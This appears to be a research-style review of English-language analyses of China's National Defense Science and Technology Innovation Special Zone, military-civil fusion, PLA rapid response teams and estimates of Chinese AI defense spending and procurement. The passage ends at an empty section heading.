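# Western Analyses of China's National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone

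## What is the Special Zone, and who has described it in English?

The National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone (国防科技创新特区) is a Chinese military program that, judging from English-language sources, funds research. It belongs to the Science and Technology Commission, an organ of China's high command, and is meant to bring civilian scientists, universities and companies into defense projects. Despite its name, it does not seem to be a place. Analysts have published little in English about the Zone itself, and far more about the system around it. The fullest account of the Zone is two paragraphs in *The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation*, an October 2020 article in The Diplomat by Marcus Clay, an analyst for the U.S. Air Force. Emily de La Bruyère's *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (2021) lists a body belonging to the Zone among the organizers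 of four technology contests but does not explain what the Zone is.

### The military system behind the Zone

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the main part of China's armed forces, which also include the People's Armed Police and a militia. The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The CMC has seven seats, but corruption investigations had reduced it to two members by July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *China’s military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026).

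Until 2016, the General Armament Department was responsible for developing the PLA's weapons. Xi abolished it that year when he reorganized the high command. Tai Ming Cheung (2023) mentions in testimony to a U.S. congressional commission that the Equipment Development Department was created out of the old department. The new department became responsible for weapons development and procurement. The Science and Technology Commission, previously a unit of the General Armament Department, became one of 15 first-level organs directly under the CMC. Clay writes that the commission began to play a much more prominent role in advising the PLA's leaders on weapons and in pushing the military and the defense industry to work together.

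Masaaki Yatsuzuka (2021), in *China's Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA*, cites China's 2019 defense white paper for the Commission's official duties, which are to administer the national strategy for defense science and technology, organize work on cutting-edge technology and promote military-civil fusion in science. Yatsuzuka, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, infers from the Commission's origins that it concentrates on military uses of new technology and cooperates with the Equipment Development Department on weapons. The Commission is easily confused with the Military Science Research Steering Committee, which the CMC created in 2017 to direct research at the PLA's own academies and universities.

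Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reported in August that two successive former directors of the Commission, one of them Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, had lost their places in China's most prestigious academic institutions without any official announcement. Clay and de La Bruyère wrote five or six years earlier, so their work does not cover what has happened to the Commission's programs since.

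Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's national strategy of combining civilian and military resources, technology and talent. Elsa Kania, in The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (2019), traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping called for "civil-military integration" (军民结合), at first mainly to turn military resources toward rebuilding the civilian economy. Military modernization became a higher priority as the economy grew. The core activities are bringing civilians into military work (民参军) and converting military work to civilian uses (军转民). Under Xi the official term changed from "integration" to "fusion", which Kania takes to imply a deeper melding that extends to logistics, talent and mobilization. China made fusion a national strategy in 2015 and in January 2017 created a central commission to direct it. The Zone is part of the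 effort to bring civilians into military work. According to Yatsuzuka, the PLA wants outsiders because it and state-owned arms makers had traditionally formed a closed system, while private money pays for a little under 80 percent of China's research and development. In 2015 and 2017 the government simplified the licenses that private companies need to enter the arms business.

### Clay's account of the Zone

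Clay translates the name as the "National Defense S&T Special Innovation Zone" and presents it as one of several new mechanisms with which the PLA hoped to speed up innovation. Clay writes that since 2018 it has become a "crucial component" of the Commission's effort to mobilize civilian people and resources for defense projects. The Zone, sponsored by the Commission's S&T Innovation Bureau, "appears to be a research funding program". Later writers should keep the "appears", because Clay cites no founding document, budget or list of grants, and seems to rely on what outsiders can see, chiefly the Zone's calls for proposals.

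Clay is firmer about who runs it, naming a "National Defense Rapid Response Small Group" with staff from the CMC and the Shenzhen government. De La Bruyère gives a fuller history of this group, writing that the Science and Technology Commission set up the first rapid response team in Shenzhen in 2018 and that further teams followed in Chongqing and Dalian. De La Bruyère bases a list of the team's tasks on an introduction to it by the Shenzhen party committee's office for military-civil fusion. The teams watch commercial technology for anything the military could use, and do field research every month. They ask companies for quick answers to defense needs, generally within 6 to 12 months. They also hold demonstrations where the military, inventors and investors can meet.

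If Clay is right about the management, a team that looks for commercial products that can be ready within a year also runs a fund for disruptive research. The two jobs are hard to combine because disruptive research seldom produces results that quickly. Neither author discusses this problem.

De La Bruyère's own evidence on the Zone sits in a table of six contests that the rapid response teams held between December 2018 and January 2020. For four of them the table gives an "Expert Group" of the Zone as a co-organizer:

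- The first, in December 2019, compared algorithms for detecting and recognizing ground targets in video of complicated urban scenes. Two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped to organize it.
- "Ground Sentinel" (January 2020) looked for ways to analyze surveillance images and video for city security. Its goals included recognizing faces, suspicious objects and dangerous behavior.
- "Unlimited Smart Communication-2020" (January 2020) tested broadband networks across buildings, city blocks and underground passages. The organizers scored teams on how well they transmitted video and voice, and on the average delay.
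- "Range Go" (January 2020) was about docking drones with precision in mid-air. State aerospace and electronics groups and several universities were among its organizers.

So the Zone has a separately named panel of specialists, which appears alongside the rapid response teams and not simply as part of them. This fits Clay's account but doesn't confirm it. The table shows the panel organizing contests but doesn't mention grants. De La Bruyère's conclusions are about the teams and military-civil fusion, so quoting them as findings about the Zone would be a mistake.

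### Spark Topics and the channels beside them

In April 2020 the Zone invited proposals for "Spark Topics" (火花课题). Clay reports that proposals had to be innovative, have disruptive potential and meet basic standards of research integrity. Under the call, a project had disruptive potential if it could "seize the S&T high ground", if the military could put it to important use, or if it could transform the way wars are fought. The test is loose because any one of these was enough, and much advanced civilian research could meet the first criterion even if no weapon was planned.

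A designated office in Beijing's Haidian District, where many of the capital's universities and technology companies are based, routinely takes such proposals, which suggests a standing program more than a single competition. Clay reads the call as a sign of "an extra sense of urgency". The article does not cover how many proposals arrived, who judged them, or how much money a successful applicant could expect.

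Clay discusses two other schemes alongside the Zone. One is the Commission's "Defense Technology Innovation Open House Day" (国防科技创新创意接待日), first held in Beijing on September 12, 2020. According to official Chinese media, 44 representatives of military and civilian universities, research institutes and technology companies met with the Commission's leaders, who then told the relevant offices what to follow up. Before the event, the Commission had "verified and accepted" 755 ideas that the public had sent in online or by mail. It planned to hold the event monthly. In choosing participants, it gave preference to younger researchers, organizations outside the traditional arms industry, and work on intelligent technologies and new weapon concepts.

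The only count of submissions in Clay's article, 755, is for the open house, not the Zone, and a submission being accepted does not mean it was funded. Clay compares the event to the U.S. Air Force's "Pitch Day", where companies present ideas to the service, but notes that no contracts were signed on the spot at the Chinese version. The figure does show that by the autumn of 2020 the Commission could attract hundreds of ideas from the public.

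The other scheme belongs to the Equipment Development Department. Around the time of the Spark Topics call, the department added a "Rapid Support" (快速支持) tab to its procurement website, the Weapons and Equipment Acquisition Information Net. Organizations can use the tab to submit projects in two categories, "rapid assistance" and "rapid conversion", the latter mainly for civilian technology with military applications. The department added the tab under its own directive to fund advanced research through rapid discovery, selection and implementation.

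Clay could not establish whether Rapid Support had any direct connection with the Commission's activities, though the article takes the timing as evidence of "a degree of coordination" between the two organs. Timing alone is weak evidence, because two organs under the same CMC, both pressed by the same leaders to move faster, could have launched similar schemes in the same spring without consulting each other.

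Yatsuzuka notes that the PLA has to publish its needs regularly if it wants private companies and researchers to come forward, and gives the department's procurement website as an example. Foreigners can therefore read about schemes like these, but a public call for proposals doesn't necessarily show what the military went on to buy.

### A zone that is not a park

In China, "zone" usually refers to land. CSIS's *Location Is Everything* recounts how the country created its first special economic zones in 1980–81 to attract foreign technology and investment, and later added other kinds of zone, such as science parks. Shenzhen is the best known of the original zones. The Special Zone's Chinese name ends in the same word, 特区, as the term for a special economic zone (经济特区), so a reader who sees it in translation could easily picture a fenced district of laboratories.

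Military-civil fusion does have districts of that kind. Kania writes that a growing number of cities and provinces have set up parks and "demonstration zones" for it. The *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, available in English from CSET, calls for a "national defense capabilities demonstration zone" (国防功能示范区) and an "aerospace and aviation city". Local governments promote these districts, and the Chinese term in the Tianjin plan, 示范区, differs from the one in the Special Zone's name.

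Clay and de La Bruyère between them mention the Special Zone's sponsoring bureau, management group, expert panel and an office that receives proposals, but no boundaries, tenants or tax breaks. The name may well be a metaphor taken from China's special economic zones, meaning that ordinary rules are relaxed, in this case the rules of military research funding. No English-language source confirms this reading. The Shenzhen government's part in running the program adds to the confusion, because Shenzhen is a special economic zone.

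### Clay's verdict

Clay writes that it "may be too early" to judge the new initiatives by their results, and that they do not completely reinvent how the PLA develops and buys weapons. Clay also acknowledges that some may see the renewed appeal to civilians as a sign that military-civil fusion had gone less smoothly than the Party wanted.

Clay nevertheless ends the article confidently, arguing that the PLA's intentions are clear and that "cultural change will take place" once new mechanisms and people with new mindsets are in place. Clay offers no test of that prediction and could hardly have done so in October 2020, when the Spark Topics call was six months old and the first open house had taken place only weeks earlier.

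### Who the authors are

Clay works at the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute and writes in a personal capacity. The Diplomat article opens with a directive from the Air Force's chief of staff, "Accelerate Change or Lose", and closes with advice to the American military. De La Bruyère co-founded Horizon Advisory, a geopolitical consultancy, and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. The Naval Postgraduate School's Acquisition Research Program supported the 2021 paper, which ends with recommendations for the Pentagon. Both authors name the Zone, but they were writing to help the United States compete with China, which may be why neither describes the program for its own sake.

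Kania is the most prominent writer on military-civil fusion in this group. In 2023 Kania was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and a doctoral candidate at Harvard. Kania's 2019 Strategy Bridge essay discusses the Science and Technology Commission and its Shenzhen rapid response group but does not name the Zone. Kania's other main works on the subject are a 2021 CNAS brief with Lorand Laskai on the myths and realities of the strategy, and congressional testimony (Kania 2023) that relies entirely on open sources. The brief was the starting point for an interview in The China Project's *The myths and realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion program* (2023).

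Cheung is a professor at the University of California San Diego and directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. Cheung studies the Chinese defense innovation system as a whole. Cheung's 2023 testimony partly covers the classified long-term plans that guide the PLA's technological modernization, and Cheung (2025) examines how China mobilizes science and technology to rival the United States.

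Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies the PLA through its use of artificial intelligence and its purchasing. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examines how the PLA is adopting AI. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers suppliers and research institutions, including "nontraditional vendors", CSET's term for PLA suppliers from outside the established state defense industry. Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul of CSET wrote on the same theme for general readers in *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (Foreign Policy, 2025).

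The Jamestown Foundation's journal China Brief follows the PLA and Chinese technology policy closely, but searches for the Zone's Chinese and English names turn up no article that covers it directly. The nearest result, the foundation's *New Military-Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, is about a different organization.

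## What do Kania and Cheung conclude about Chinese defense innovation?

Elsa Kania and Tai Ming Cheung both conclude that China has become much better at developing military technology, but that bureaucracy, corruption and closed markets still hold it back. Kania looks mainly at the channels through which the PLA reaches universities and private companies, and Cheung at the party and state machinery above them. Kania's 2018 brief, 2019 essay and 2023 testimony do not mention the Special Zone by name, nor do Cheung's papers of 2018, 2019 and 2025. Their findings concern the Science and Technology Commission, which sponsors the Zone, and the defense industry as a whole.

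### Kania on the Commission and its American models

In *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, Kania (2018) wrote that the Science and Technology Commission seeks to act as a "DARPA with Chinese characteristics", but cited no source for this. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk research for the US military. The brief covers artificial intelligence and quantum science. Private companies had made most of China's progress in artificial intelligence, and universities had made most of it in quantum science. The PLA therefore needed access to their work, and Kania thought it faced considerable obstacles.

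Kania was more careful a year later in The Strategy Bridge, writing only that the Commission "has been described" as a counterpart to DARPA. Kania added that some Chinese reports called the Commission's rapid response group in Shenzhen "China's DIUx". DIUx was the original name of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which quickly brings commercial technology into the US military. The Shenzhen group's early projects included human-machine cooperation and target recognition software.

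Kania argued more broadly in 2019 that military-civil fusion partly imitates the United States. Chinese scholars still cite a mid-1990s report on civil-military integration by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research arm of Congress, and people in Beijing mentioned it to Kania. But American ties between the military and industry grew over decades, starting in World War II, while China was trying to create something similar quickly and by plan. Kania judged the result still largely aspirational. Kania found no explicit sign that Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent was deeply involved in military research, apart from a joint laboratory between Baidu and a state electronics group and some looser links involving Alibaba. This is weak evidence that they were not deeply involved, since Kania also noted that companies with business abroad may prefer to keep such work quiet.

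Kania (2020), in *Minds at War*, gives more detail on what the Commission does. The Commission oversees expert groups of leading scientists and has funded a biology program that covers military brain science, materials that imitate living tissue, and human enhancement. The biology program supports the DARPA comparison better than anything in the 2018 brief, because the Commission is paying for research with distant and uncertain uses. The sourcing is uneven, though. In the endnote on the expert groups, Kania offers further details on request. Kania also briefly mentions a Commission fund for cutting-edge technologies, without giving its name or size, so there is no basis for identifying it with the Zone.

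### Waste and the risk of surprise

In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania (2023) described more programs than before but reached much the same conclusion. Results had been uneven, with more progress in emerging industries than in traditional arms sectors. Officials and companies relabeled existing work as fusion because fusion was a central priority. Kania thought the programs probably involved more waste and duplication than the United States would tolerate, and raised the possibility of future corruption investigations.

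Kania nevertheless warned that fusion raises the risk of technological surprise. A wasteful system can still surprise a rival if a few of its projects succeed, but the testimony contains no case in which fusion has done this. Kania's main support is that the PLA has repeatedly modernized faster than outsiders predicted. That record covers the whole military and doesn't show what fusion contributed.

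The rapid response teams are Kania's best example of the PLA trying a new method and then expanding it. By 2023 there was a unit in Shaanxi in addition to the three that de La Bruyère had listed, and the teams had supported work ranging from COVID response to drone swarms. Kania does not name any product that the military bought through them.

Kania changed two factual claims between 2019 and 2023 without explanation. In 2019 Kania put the funds announced for military-civil fusion at hundreds of billions of yuan, but in 2023 at tens of billions for roughly 2016 to 2020. Kania warned both times that nobody could tell how much of this money had been invested. In 2019 Kania also corrected the investor Peter Thiel for claiming that the Communist Party had written fusion into its constitution, but in 2023 testified that the party had done so in October 2017.

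### How many private firms took part?

Kania's 2023 testimony has three figures on private companies in defense work, all from Chinese sources:

- About 1,000 private enterprises held the Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate as of 2016. Many projects on advanced weapons required it.
- About 2,300 private companies held a similar permit for equipment manufacturers as of 2018.
- Chinese experts estimated that 2 percent of private high-technology enterprises took part in defense projects as of 2019, mostly in supporting roles.

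The 2016 and 2018 figures are for different permits, and Kania writes that some companies almost certainly held both, so the figures do not show that participation more than doubled. The 2 percent estimate comes from a newspaper article, and Kania does not give the number of enterprises it is a percentage of.

The barriers are better documented. Companies faced long applications and overlapping regulators, and at first many did not understand what the military wanted or how it bought things. The government later cut the number of required certificates from four to three. Proposals for a law on military-civil fusion, first raised in 2012 and again in 2018, appear to have stalled. Kania thinks such a law might have helped by protecting the intellectual property of companies that work with the military.

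Kania believes participation has grown since, but describes the evidence as anecdotal and incomplete. The figures are therefore a better guide to the years around the Zone's appearance, which Clay dates to 2018, than to the present. Permits are also a poor measure of actual business, and contract awards are a better one. Analysts have since studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defense awards from 2023 and 2024, according to CSET's *China’s growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* (2025).

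### Cheung: from absorbing technology to inventing it

For decades, China modernized its weapons by acquiring foreign technology, taking it apart and adapting it to local needs. In *How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise*, Cheung (2018) calls this the "absorptive-statist" model, in which the state directs the work and most of that work is absorbing foreign technology. The model saves time and money, and it carries little risk because someone else has already shown that the technology can be built. A country that relies on it invests heavily in engineers who can copy and improve a design, and less in research.

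Those strengths are of limited use for original innovation, which Cheung says requires a strong research system, highly skilled people, and close links between the researchers who develop a weapon and the officials who buy it. In 2018, Cheung judged that China's results were still mostly imitations, some of them advanced, though the system had begun to shift toward original work in the mid-2010s.

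Cheung describes China's defense innovation system in the 1990s as an "ossified dinosaur" and attributes its later improvement to outside pressure, above all from the country's leaders. They can force rival agencies to cooperate, protect a project's funding and rescue it when managers fail. Foreign threats make them more willing to do so, as happened after the 1991 Gulf War and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, Cheung (2019) counted more than 30 publicly reported events on military and defense technology that Xi attended between November 2012 and October 2016, considerably more than his predecessors had. This count shows Xi's attention to the subject but not its results, and Cheung accepts that leaders' support achieves little without plans, money and institutions to carry it out.

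Cheung expanded the argument in a 2022 book about China as a "techno-security state". On its page for the book, *Innovate to Dominate*, Cheung's institute, IGCC, defines "techno-security" as the area where national security, innovation and economic development meet. Cheung argues that top-down mobilization has worked so far, but that the hardest test comes as China competes directly with the United States. This follows from the 2018 brief, because a country that reaches the front no longer has a leader to copy.

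### The acquisition reforms and what they left in place

The 2019 chapter assesses Xi's reorganization of the high command. Cheung thought the Equipment Development Department had a better chance of managing weapons programs across the whole military than its predecessor, which had favored the ground forces. Cheung also thought the Science and Technology Commission's promotion showed that Xi was serious about advanced research. Its director, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, was a physicist with expertise in particle accelerators and high-power microwaves. Cheung called these early thoughts speculative.

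(Readers who move between Cheung's works should watch the abbreviation CSTC. In 2019 it stands for the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. In 2025 it stands for the Central Science and Technology Commission, a separate party body that dates from 2023.)

Cheung identified five weaknesses in the defense industry:

- **Monopoly.** One or two state corporations dominated each of the six arms sectors. The PLA usually gave them contracts without competition and invited bids only for noncombat goods such as logistics supplies.
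- **Fragmentation.** Different units handled research, testing, procurement, production and maintenance, and often shared little information. Decisions required long bargaining among them.
- **Weak contracts.** A contract for a complex weapon could be one or two pages long, with no clear terms on quality, price or schedule.
- **Pricing.** Contractors received their costs plus 5 percent, so a company that cut its costs from 100 million yuan to 80 million would see its profit fall from 5 million to 4 million.
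- **Corruption.** Cheung considered it widespread but could not judge its extent, because officials published almost nothing about cases in the industry.

Several of these problems would hurt a newcomer more than an established state corporation. A small company with a good idea has no guaranteed customer, and a 5 percent margin leaves it little reason to risk its own money on research. Pilot reforms of the pricing system began in 2014, but Cheung called them modest and expected fierce resistance from the industry.

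Cheung still concluded that China's move from follower to original innovator was "likely to succeed", citing combined leadership support, investment and reform. The chapter has stronger evidence of financial growth than of invention. Profits at the ten big arms corporations rose from 15 billion yuan in 2004 to 120 billion in 2015, but monopolies that can pass on their costs may earn more without inventing anything. Many of the reforms the chapter describes were still plans or had only just begun.

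### Cheung's view in 2025

Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, calls the current system the "Strong Authoritarian Mobilization and Innovation" (SAMI) model. Under Mao, China was poor and could afford only a few major projects, chiefly nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. Xi's system keeps the Mao-era central control and ability to direct resources from across the country, but it covers far more fields and puts more weight on original research, while still absorbing existing technology.

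Control has moved further up the hierarchy. Cheung describes three high-level bodies in charge of strategic technology: a CMC leading group for defense, a party commission for military-civil fusion, and the new Central Science and Technology Commission, mainly for civilian work. In 2019, Cheung treated the promotion of the CMC's own Science and Technology Commission as an important signal, but that commission appears once in the 2025 report, in a list of bodies likely to handle military matters. Private companies take part in this system, but often as members of teams that the state assembles. State-owned enterprises lead the two dozen central "innovation consortia", which bring together companies, universities and research institutes to work on selected technologies.

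Cheung says the September 2025 military parade in Beijing demonstrated that the arms industry is "decisively shifting" toward original innovation. It included hypersonic missiles, a laser air-defense system and large uncrewed submarines. A parade can prove that the hardware exists, but not that it works as intended or that much of the design is new. Cheung's other evidence is more mixed. A 2019 study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering found that China lagged the world's leaders in 15 of 26 manufacturing sectors, and a later assessment expected it to still trail in 2030 in sectors including integrated circuits and aircraft engines. Cheung writes that China needs at least another one to two decades to build a world-class system for original innovation, and that it has a long way to go before it catches up with the United States overall.

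Events since 2025 have made the emphasis on leadership harder to assess. Cheung saw strength in the rise of officials with defense-industry backgrounds, who held four of the 24 seats on the Politburo elected in 2022. One of the four was a vice chairman of the CMC, which corruption investigations have since largely emptied. If projects need high-level backing to overcome bureaucratic resistance, the loss of so many senior officers could slow the ones that depended on them. The investigations could also remove people who were obstructing those projects or stealing from them.

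### How far do the DARPA and DIU comparisons hold?

Kania never tests the American comparisons point by point, but the evidence in these works allows a rough check.

DARPA largely lets its program managers, who serve for a few years, choose which problems to work on and build programs around their own technical ideas. The Commission has a partly similar arrangement in its expert groups, which guide research, but it also has a role in national planning that DARPA lacks. Cheung notes that in 2017 it issued a five-year plan with the civilian science ministry, covering fields from quantum technology to new materials. The rapid response teams are closer to their American model, DIU, because they also publish a military need and ask companies for solutions.

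Funding is the hardest point to compare because DARPA publishes its budget, while Kania and Cheung give none for the Commission. The Commission is also not the only military funder of advanced research. According to Kania's 2018 brief, the Equipment Development Department has paid for work on quantum radar and sensing through a separate laboratory fund. DIU pays companies to build prototypes, whereas Kania describes the Chinese teams organizing competitions and partnerships but gives no contract values.

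The teams closely resemble DIU in speed. Kania writes that they usually set short deadlines, which is consistent with the 6 to 12 months de La Bruyère reports. Neither Kania nor Cheung says how long the Commission's research projects last.

Both DIU and the Chinese teams exist to reach companies outside the usual arms industry. Judging by Kania's figures, Chinese companies seem to have had more trouble than American ones moving from a successful demonstration to regular military work, at least until the late 2010s, because many weapons projects required certificates. Kania points out that American companies also complain about red tape.

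Clay objects to comparing the Commission to DARPA, arguing that it lacks DARPA's vision and research prowess. This is compatible with Kania's 2018 wording, which described what the Commission was trying to become. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so its prowess lies in choosing problems and people well. Outsiders could judge the Commission on that only if they knew which projects it had backed and what came of them. The DARPA comparison also covers only one part of the Commission's job. "China's DIU" is a safer label because the teams' method is visible in their public calls.

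### Where Kania and Cheung disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement between Kania and Cheung comes from their focus on different questions. Kania doubts whether China can fuse its civilian and military economies. Cheung was optimistic in 2019 that the arms industry could learn to invent, though he wrote in the same chapter that earlier attempts at civil-military integration had little tangible success. Both would be right if China built excellent missiles in state laboratories while most private companies stayed out of defense work.

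They also trace the system to different origins because they study different parts of it. Kania thinks the rapid response teams are based on American models, while Cheung sees a return to the Cold War arrangement in which a party commission set up in 1962 ran the nuclear and missile programs.

Kania and Cheung differ more seriously over the value of central control. Kania argued in 2019 that party control and ideology might impede innovation, and that American companies' freedom to refuse military work was an advantage. Kania advised the United States to strengthen its own system instead of copying China's. Cheung treats authoritarian mobilization as one of China's main assets. Cheung doesn't want the United States to copy China's system either, but considers American policy too fragmented and recommends creating a cabinet-level science and technology department.

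Kania and Cheung also disagree about how military-civil fusion relates to the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which Xi spoke about publicly to military delegates in 2023. Kania treats this phrase as the goal of fusion. In 2025, Cheung interprets it as a bigger and bolder approach than fusion, but acknowledges that very little public information about it exists. Cheung's 2019 chapter supports Kania's reading, since it quotes Xi giving almost the same phrase as a central goal of fusion. If Cheung's later reading is right, programs that began under the fusion strategy, including the Zone, may now have different priorities. Neither author follows an individual program closely enough to show whether this has happened.

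## What do contracts, requests and spending estimates show?

The PLA asks outside suppliers for a wide range of technology, mostly through small purchases, but state-owned companies still win the largest contracts. No published figure shows what the Special Zone spends. De La Bruyère's study of the rapid response teams is the most directly relevant to the Zone because it names the Zone's expert group. Four CSET studies cover only AI. One estimates public research spending, and the other three analyze military purchasing documents.

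### What the rapid response teams asked for

De La Bruyère collected 57 technology requests that the teams published between April 2018 and April 2020, added the six contests, and sorted all 63 by technology. Seventeen involved autonomy and guidance, 17 sensing and networks, 14 manufacturing, and eight power systems. The remaining seven were mostly medical items and explosives. Sorted by setting, maritime projects were the largest group with 16, followed by air projects with 14.

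Many of the requests were specific, such as those for a deep-water motor, a small aircraft that a soldier could throw, and a way to take over the radio link of small drones in cities. The teams also asked for low-cost missile technology, so they were not looking only for finished commercial products.

In De La Bruyère's appendix, 39 of the 57 requests list a deadline. Of these, 29 allowed exactly 12 months, four allowed six months, and three for COVID-19 equipment allowed between 5 and 30 days. Of all 57 requests, 37 date from the first four months of 2020. Either the teams had become much busier by then or some older requests were no longer online.

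Advanced algorithms and software were not prominent among the requests. De La Bruyère offers three possible explanations without choosing between them: the PLA may keep such work more secret, the work may take too long for a rapid program, or it may be a lower priority. The paper's lack of a software category may also play a part. Drones that recognize and track targets, for example, depend heavily on algorithms, but a request for them would be counted under another category.

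Algorithms seem to have mattered more in the contests linked to the Zone than in the teams' ordinary requests. Three of the six contests were about processing satellite images, photographs or video, and the Zone's expert group is listed as a co-organizer of two of those three.

The Zone's expert group is the only co-organizer listed for "Ground Sentinel", the contest in analyzing city surveillance video. The organizers gave priority to applicants that had already supported the security systems of national ministries or provinces. This favored established surveillance suppliers over complete newcomers, although some of those suppliers may never have worked for the PLA.

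De La Bruyère takes the contest as evidence that military-civil fusion also produces tools for civilian life, in this case for watching city streets. The description supports that reading, since the stated purpose was security in the core of a city. But it lists no winner, prize or later contract.

### How Acharya and Arnold estimated AI research spending

The first CSET study, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), used government accounts to estimate what China's central and local governments spent on AI research and development in 2018. Ministry of Finance figures listed 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) for research and development in all fields. The ministry did not say how much of this went to AI, so Acharya and Arnold estimated the share from two large civilian programs that publish descriptions of their projects.

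Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation to estimate AI's share of basic research. A keyword search found that AI accounted for 3.1 percent of the foundation's grant money, while its own statistics implied between 1.2 and 3.2 percent. They used the National Key R&D Programs for applied research. Of 594 sub-projects, 22 met a strict definition of AI and 85 met a generous one that included robotics and "smart" systems. They settled on 3 to 10 percent of funding. Applying these shares to the ministry's totals gave an estimate of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for civilian AI research.

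The defense share was harder to estimate because China does not publish a defense research budget. They calculated it in three steps:

1. The ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan of spending on science and technology but assigned only 523.9 billion to specific items. Following earlier scholars, Acharya and Arnold presumed that at least some of the remaining 308.8 billion was military. They used all of it to get an upper limit.
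2. They assumed that about 60 percent of this money paid for research and development, a share taken from a study of 2011 spending. That made about 185 billion yuan ($27 billion).
3. They assumed that the military spent roughly the same share on AI as civilian agencies did, between 1 and 10 percent. The result was 1.8 billion to 19 billion yuan ($300 million to $2.7 billion).

The actual amount could be below even the lower figure, which still treats all the unassigned money as military, something Acharya and Arnold considered highly unlikely. According to an endnote, only 88 billion yuan of the unassigned money came from the central government, and the scholars they followed had studied only central spending. Applied to the central money alone, the same method gives an upper limit of about 5 billion yuan, or less than $0.8 billion.

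Acharya and Arnold estimated, with very low certainty, that China's total public spending on AI research was $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. They asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from their figures and not to cite the components separately. They concluded that China probably spent a few billion dollars in 2018, and at most closer to $10 billion.

The study does not name the Zone. The Zone's grants could be part of the unassigned 308.8 billion yuan, or the military could pay for them from the regular defense budget, which this calculation does not cover. In either case, the method could not identify them separately.

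### Was Chinese AI spending in the tens of billions?

Acharya and Arnold were more confident in rejecting claims that China's government invested tens of billions of dollars a year in AI research, since such spending would have taken up a very large part of the $63 billion reported for all fields.

Their main example of a higher figure came from VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general who in 2018 estimated total spending on AI systems in China at $12 billion for 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not say that this was government money or for research. Commentators later compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's planned research spending of about $4 billion, which made China look far ahead.

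Kania's 2019 figure of hundreds of billions of yuan and CSET's estimate could both be right, because they measure different things. Kania's figure covers funds announced for military-civil fusion as a whole, whereas Acharya and Arnold estimated one year's spending on AI research alone. The currencies also differ, and 100 billion yuan was only about $14.5 billion at the rate Acharya and Arnold used.

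The announced sizes of government-backed funds can make spending look much larger than it is. Chinese governments set up "guidance funds", which combine some public money with a larger amount from companies and investors and then buy stakes in businesses. A fund can open with far less than its target, as Shanghai's AI fund did in August 2019 with a tenth of its planned $15 billion. Acharya and Arnold found 48 guidance funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. They assumed that the funds had raised no more than a third of this by late 2018 and would invest at most a fifth of their capital in a year, or about $40 billion. They estimated that $2 billion to $8 billion of that would go to AI businesses, which might spend only a fraction of it on research.

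CSET cites a South China Morning Post article on *Harnessed Lightning*, the center's 2021 study of military purchases, for the claim that China's military could be investing more in AI than the American military. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 estimate of less than $3 billion for Chinese defense research on AI, because buying AI equipment and paying for AI research are different kinds of spending and the two studies cover different years.

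### From budgets to suppliers

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and colleagues examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. They sorted the contracts into seven types of military use and identified 273 suppliers. Fewer than 8 percent of the suppliers were on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations.

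Contracts are better evidence of what the PLA wants to use than strategy documents are. But these contracts were for equipment, and the Zone's known calls were for research proposals. A Zone project would appear in such records only if it led to a purchase that the buyer made public.

In 2025, CSET used a much larger set of documents, the 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. It searched the notices for AI-related terms, had a language model check each one, and had a person decide when the two methods disagreed. The total is a generous count of AI purchases, because the definition covered drones, simulators and data processing, and the accepted terms for project titles included "software" and "server".

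About three-quarters of the notices gave a price, totaling $535.5 million over two years. China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year, so the published awards are a tiny part of it. The PLA published 1,249 notices from May to December 2024, compared with 1,039 in the same months of 2023. CSET calls this a 16 percent increase, but the increase between those two counts is 20 percent.

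In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. CSET studied the 338 that won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Disclosed value | Average award | Awards without a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

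State-owned enterprises made up 12 percent of the suppliers in this group but received 63 percent of the disclosed money. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state defense conglomerate, won 90 contracts. The speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win 20 or more.

### How new are the nontraditional vendors?

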